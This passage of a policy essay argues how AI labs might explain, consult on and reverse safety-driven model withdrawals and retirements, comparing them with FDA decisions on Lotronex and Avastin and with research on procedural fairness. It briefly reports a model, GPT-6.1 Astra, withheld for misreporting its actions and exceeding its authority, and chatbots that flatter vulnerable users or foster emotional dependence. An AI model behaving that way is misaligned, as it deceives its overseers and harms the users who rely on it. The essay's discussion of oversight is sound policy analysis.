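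At that point the FDA knew of 27 cases of ischemic colitis. The drug's maker, Glaxo Wellcome, withdrew it in November, after at least 49 cases, according to the FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information*. Some of the people in the second count probably took the drug during the months when the FDA was relying on warnings. The difference of 22 is an inexact measure of the harm caused by waiting, because the first count included patients in clinical trials and some people in the second may have fallen ill before the petition.

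### Reasons that would help attackers

A full explanation of a safety decision can be dangerous. If a lab withdraws a model because a certain kind of prompt makes it give instructions for a biological weapon, publishing the prompt would help anyone who wants to try it on a similar model. Drug regulators seldom have this problem. The FDA could tell the public exactly how Lotronex damaged people's intestines because the information did not help anyone hurt others.

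A lab can still say what kind of danger it found, how serious it was, who checked the evidence and when it expects to publish more. The reports about GPT-6.1 Astra did roughly this. Readers learned that the model misreported its actions and exceeded its authority, but not how to make it do so. Similarly, security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately and publish the details after the maker has fixed it.

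The lab could show outside experts all the evidence, including the part that must stay secret, and let them publish their conclusion. YouGov's survey for Anthropic found that Americans trust independent experts with decisions about AI far more than they trust AI companies. But the experts would need to be free to say that the evidence was weak, and users would still have to take their word.

Many safety reasons for changing a model don't need to be secret. An attacker gains little from learning that a chatbot flatters people in a manic episode or discourages them from seeing friends. A lab might withhold this information because of a lawsuit, but that protects the company rather than the public. The dispute over Fable 5's hidden safeguards suggests that people want to know a restriction exists, even if the lab can't explain exactly how it works.

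### People a consultation would miss

The users who most want to keep a model may be the ones it endangers. Wu notes that one of the improvements OpenAI listed for GPT-5 was less "unhealthy" emotional reliance than with GPT-4o. A user who relied on GPT-4o in that way would probably defend it in a consultation. A model may also endanger people who don't use it, such as the victims of a cyberattack it helped to plan, and a company that consults only its users will not hear from them.

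The FDA faced a similar problem in 2011 over Avastin, a cancer drug made by Genentech. It had approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in February 2008 under a scheme that lets promising drugs reach patients early, on condition that later studies confirm the benefit. *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval* (Karst, 2011) reports that the approval rested on one study, in which the drug delayed worsening of the disease by 5.5 months. Two later studies found much shorter delays. The FDA proposed to withdraw the approval for breast cancer, and Genentech asked for a hearing.

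Sekeres (2022), a doctor who sat on the panel, describes protesters gathering outside in pink T-shirts, some with signs saying "It's MY cancer! It should be MY decision!" Thirty-four members of the public spoke, including 13 women who had taken Avastin, and several credited it with keeping them alive. An FDA representative then described two women who had died after taking the drug, one from a perforated bowel and one from bleeding in the lungs. Sekeres wrote that the panel had heard from the living and that the representative "spoke for those who died."

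The women who testified knew better than anyone what the treatment felt like, but they could not know how long they would have lived without it. In the original study, patients who took Avastin with chemotherapy lived an average of 26.7 months, compared with 25.2 for those on chemotherapy alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Similarly, a user who says GPT-4o prevented their suicide may be right, but a lab can't estimate the model's overall effect from such accounts. The lab also needs evidence about people who came to harm, and a consultation could include someone whose job is to present it.

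Users who are attached to a model can still have a say in how a lab carries out a restriction, even if the lab has good reason not to let them decide whether to impose it. They know which dates would be hardest for them, what they need to save from old conversations and what kind of help they would accept. The lab should tell them plainly that it is only asking about how to carry out the restriction, since inviting them to debate the restriction itself would be pseudo-voice.

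The Avastin hearing also shows the limits of what a hearing can achieve. The panel voted 6–0 for withdrawal, according to ecancer. Its only patient representative said that everyone had wanted the drug to succeed, but the studies "did not bear out that hope." Medical Xpress (2011) reported that patients in the audience erupted in shouts immediately after the vote. In November the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, published a 69-page decision to withdraw the approval. She said she had reached it through "a rigorous process," as quoted in KFF Health News' *FDA Pulls Approval Of Avastin For Breast Cancer*.

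These patients had received far more notice, voice and explanation than ChatGPT users ever have. They also lost less than they would have under a complete ban. Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer, and Medicare had said it would keep paying, according to The New York Times. But nobody knows how they would have reacted without a hearing, and people who travel to a protest are not typical patients. Many of them also wanted patients and doctors to make the decision themselves, and the FDA could not meet that demand by listening to them.

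More generally, fair procedures may have less effect on people with strong convictions. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, describes research by Linda Skitka in which deeply held moral beliefs predicted acceptance of court and legislative decisions better than judgments about fairness did. MacCoun finds the limits of this effect unclear, because litigants surely feel strongly about their own cases and yet respond to fair treatment. Users who think deleting a companion is wrong in itself may be closer to Skitka's participants than to ordinary litigants.

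A rigorous process does not guarantee the right answer. The European Medicines Agency also reviewed Avastin and concluded that its benefits outweighed its risks when combined with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel. An American patient who knew this could reasonably disagree with the FDA. Two labs could likewise examine the same evidence about emotional dependence and decide differently, which is one reason to publish as much of that evidence as possible.

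### Reversing a decision under pressure

If a lab restores a model after a protest, it may be correcting a mistake or teaching users that enough protest will overturn a safety decision. The return of GPT-4o in August 2025 is a weak test of this because OpenAI had removed the model to make ChatGPT simpler. The drug Lotronex is a better test because it was withdrawn for safety reasons and brought back after patients objected.

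After Glaxo withdrew Lotronex in November 2000, patients wrote to the FDA in large numbers to ask for it back. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug center, answered them that December in *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* (Woodcock, 2000). She acknowledged that the condition Lotronex treated could be debilitating and that many users had suffered no serious side effects. She reported 70 serious cases. She also disclosed that the FDA had offered to let Glaxo keep selling the drug under close supervision, but that the company had chosen to withdraw it.

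In June 2002 the FDA allowed Lotronex back on the market. It was the first drug withdrawn over safety concerns to return to the American market, according to California Healthline's *FDA Allows Irritable Bowel Syndrome Drug Lotronex to Return to Market*. BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002) reports that an FDA official said there had been "a lot of pressure not to do it," but that the decision was based on strong demand from patients.

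Lotronex returned to the market under new restrictions, however. The FDA limited it to women with severe symptoms, mainly diarrhea, whom other treatments had not helped (FDA, 2002). Fewer than 5 percent of irritable bowel syndrome cases are severe. Doctors had to enroll in a program before prescribing the drug and promise to report serious side effects. Patients were to stop taking it after four weeks if it had not controlled their symptoms, according to *Bowel drug to go back on market*. Many patients praised the decision, while Public Citizen condemned it.

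Later evidence suggests the drug's return was reasonable. The FDA relaxed the restrictions in 2016 and has since ended the special program, though a prominent warning remains. Reports of the two main complications have been stable since 2002. That alone would not be reassuring, because fewer people now take the drug, but a separate analysis of women who started it between 2016 and 2020 found about the expected rate of ischemic colitis.

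Patients' protests helped correct a decision that had been too sweeping by getting it reconsidered, and outside advisers then recommended a restricted return. A lab could allow for similar corrections by saying, when it withdraws a model, what would change its mind. It might require a new safeguard that passes a stated test, or evidence that a particular group is helped much more than harmed. If the lab later restores the model, it can point to the condition that was met, and if thousands more people sign a petition but nothing else changes, it can keep the restriction without appearing arbitrary.

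Restricted access would be harder to design for a chatbot. The FDA could reserve Lotronex for the sickest patients because they had the most to gain, and nothing in its account suggests that they were also the most likely to suffer the side effects. If a chatbot's danger is emotional dependence, limiting access to its most devoted users could select the people at greatest risk. Patients also had to get Lotronex through a doctor, while a subscriber can pick an old model from a menu without any such oversight, so a lab would need other checks, such as limits on long conversations or a regular review of how people are doing.

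### When safety also saves money

Removing an old model can both protect users and free computing power, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. Glaxo's refusal to sell Lotronex under supervision was equally hard to interpret. Woodcock's letter gives no reason for it, and patients could believe either that the company was being cautious or that it thought a small, closely monitored market wasn't worth the trouble.

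Mills reports similar doubts inside AI companies, where employees who know about the unreleased models fear executives will choose profits over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company may slow down "even when it costs us." A safety claim is more believable when the decision hurts the company, as delaying a new model does. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Retiring an old model that few people use does the company little harm and may save it money, so it provides much less evidence of good motives.

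A lab can respond by admitting both motives and giving some evidence for the one users doubt. It could publish how much it will save and spend part of the savings on refunds or help for the people affected. It could also adopt its safety standard before it knows which models will fail. OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it applied a standard even when inconvenient. If OpenAI applied the same published standard to a popular older model, users would have less reason to suspect a pretext. A standard that only the company can interpret is less convincing. Johnson reports that Amodei could extend Anthropic's delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January, which leaves the judgment to Anthropic.

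Hiding a commercial motive would be a mistake even when safety is the main reason for a change. Users who discover the motive later will probably doubt the safety reason too, and the lab may need them to believe its next warning.

### Acting before attachment forms

Naito argues that labs should measure how attached users are becoming to a model from the start, as well as planning its withdrawal carefully. As people grow attached, they start to experience any change as the loss of a companion, which makes it harder for companies or regulators to act. A company may then keep an old model running to avoid a backlash, even if newer models are safer. Naito concludes that attachment shortens the period in which safety measures are still politically and commercially possible.

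The argument rests partly on a comparison of four cases. People mostly complained about performance, cost or creative limits when Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion got safety filters and when OpenAI moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Many users grieved when Replika restricted roleplay and when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Naito concludes that how severe a backlash is depends on how attached people are and whether they can reverse the change.

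That is plausible but weakly supported. Naito chose the four cases, which differ in many other ways, and did not measure attachment over time in any of them. Later events also show that a lab can still act after users become attached. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite petitions from its most attached users, although their attachment made the decision more painful and difficult.

Naito recommends measuring attachment before and during a model's release, using evidence such as sustained daily use, repeated returns after a retirement notice, and voluntary surveys about how people would feel if they lost the model. Labs would introduce new models gradually, publish clear retirement schedules, and briefly run the old and new models side by side. They would take extra care in countries where people become attached sooner. A company could also be tempted to use these measurements to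 make its product more addictive, so an outside body should probably see them too.

A lab's main difficulty is having to act early, when it knows least. Some Lotronex patients suffered serious complications of constipation that had not appeared in the trials before approval, and doctors saw them only after many more people had taken the drug. If a lab waits for comparable evidence about a chatbot, users may already be attached to it, but if the lab acts immediately, it may remove something harmless that people would have enjoyed.

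As a compromise, a lab could release a companion feature provisionally, telling users from the start that it is on trial for six months and will end unless certain results are good. The cancer drug Avastin was approved on similar terms, yet patients fought hard to keep it. They had more reason to object than someone trying a new chatbot voice, but the example suggests that a warning on the first day does not stop people from coming to depend on something.

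Holding a model back before release avoids most of this problem. Unlike a retirement, the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra left no one grieving for a model they had talked to every night. A lab with serious doubts about how people will bond with a model can resolve them with the least disruption in the weeks before launch.

### Whether fair procedures pacify people

Fair treatment can help users accept a justified restriction, but a company can also use it to get them to accept a bad decision. MacCoun discusses this danger as false consciousness, the Marxist idea that institutions keep people from seeing their real interests. A company can easily offer respect and a chance to speak, and these can distract people from an unfair result.

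He gives an example from a study of personal injury cases. The lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but one of them feared that his client would refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness stand. She then accepted the same settlement, though nothing she said could have changed the amount.

MacCoun also cites the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1952 described how swindlers "cool the mark out" by helping a victim accept the loss quietly. Goffman saw similar methods in ordinary life, such as giving a failed manager an impressive title elsewhere. An AI company's sympathetic letter, support page and suggested replacement model could serve the same purpose.

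Lind and three colleagues interviewed 996 people who had lost their jobs and found that those who felt badly treated during the dismissal were more likely to sue. They estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per dismissal by making sure people felt they had been treated honestly and respectfully. If some of the avoided lawsuits would have been justified, part of that saving would have come from workers not claiming compensation they deserved.

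Lind, Kanfer and Earley saw the same risk in their own experiment, in which students commented on a decision after the experimenter had openly told them it was final. The researchers warned that the effect would be stronger when an authority hides the fact that comments make no difference. Poor explanations may work too. MacCoun cites research in which people at a disadvantage readily accepted explanations with little content.

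One reply is that fair treatment benefits people even when it does not change the result. A woman may feel better after telling her story to a judge, and psychologists regard adjusting to what people cannot change as part of healthy coping. Tyler and others add that a society with scarce resources needs ways for people to accept losing. But this reply works only if the decision is sound, because people would take little comfort in learning that they had been helped to cope with an injustice.

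MacCoun's better reply is that researchers can investigate pacification. They can check why the authority chose the procedure, whether what people say ever affects the result, and whether people understand how much influence they have. For an AI lab, this would mean publishing which decisions changed after consultations and letting outsiders compare the comments with the outcomes. If a lab has held ten consultations without changing any decisions, users should know that before they join another.

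The objection is also less worrying in practice, because procedures do not reliably pacify people. A two-day hearing failed to calm the Avastin protesters, and in the Swedish experiments people on the losing side mostly still objected. But the objection matters most in safety cases, where an error is hard to see from outside. If Woodcock's polite letter had satisfied every Lotronex patient, the pressure that led to the drug's return might have disappeared. A lab that becomes very good at making people accept restrictions therefore needs another way to find out that a restriction is wrong, such as an outside review that takes place whether or not anyone complains.

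### Procedures for emergencies, retirements and routine changes

A lab can't use the same procedure for a model that is helping someone plan an attack today, an aging model that it wants to retire next year, and a small change of tone. The procedure it can reasonably offer depends mainly on how much harm waiting would cause.

| | Emergency withdrawal | Scheduled retirement | Routine tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
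| When to use it | Waiting would do more harm than sudden loss, even with temporary limits | The lab has time to prepare users | The change is small and easy to undo |
| Notice | At the moment of withdrawal | Months | When the change takes effect |
| Reasons | Kind of danger at once, details when safe | Full reasons, including costs | A short, specific note |
| Voice | During the review afterward | Before the date is final | Regular panels and complaints |
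| Way back | Review by a fixed date, with restricted return possible | Later date or continued access for some | Rollback |

In an emergency, the lab should act first. It can still tell every affected user immediately, inside the product, what it has withdrawn and what kind of danger it found. Outside experts would review the decision by a date the lab announces on the first day, perhaps 30 days later. Both users and people who might be harmed could give evidence. The reviewers would need the power to recommend full restoration, a restricted return or permanent removal.

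A fixed date matters because temporary measures tend to last. Lotronex patients waited 19 months for the kind of supervised program that the FDA had been willing to accept before the withdrawal. Delay can also keep a product on the market. Karst notes that in August 2010 the FDA proposed to withdraw midodrine, which it had approved provisionally in 1996. Someone requested a hearing, but more than a year later the agency had apparently not scheduled one.

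A scheduled retirement gives the lab time to consult users before it sets the date. It could survey a random sample of them, separately recruit those who depend on the model most, and publish a reply to the main objections. The lab could still be retiring the model for safety reasons, for example because a newer model is somewhat better at recognizing a crisis, even if the old one isn't dangerous enough to withdraw immediately. Temporary limits on the riskiest uses would then make a longer notice period acceptable. If a serious new danger appeared during that period, the lab could switch to the emergency procedure and explain why.

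Routine tuning needs a lighter procedure, because a lab that consulted everyone about every adjustment could hardly improve its models. Users could get a note in the product and a link to examples chosen by a fixed rule, so that the lab does not show only flattering ones. A standing panel of users could try changes in advance and report problems. The same procedure would apply to the rules for refusals, except that the lab might leave out details that would help people get around them.

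But small changes can add up. A lab could make a model slightly less warm every month until its users no longer recognized it, without announcing a retirement. To prevent this, the lab could keep an old version and regularly ask daily users to compare it with the current one without knowing which is which. If most of them judged the current version much worse, the lab would have to handle further changes as it would a retirement.

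A lab would also be tempted to choose the category that suits it. It could avoid a consultation by calling a retirement an "emergency", or avoid attention by calling a new restriction "routine". The lab could publish the category and its reason for choosing it each time, and the outside experts could check a sample every year. If they found that an "emergency" had not been urgent, the lab could restore the model for the notice period users should have had, unless that would put someone in danger.
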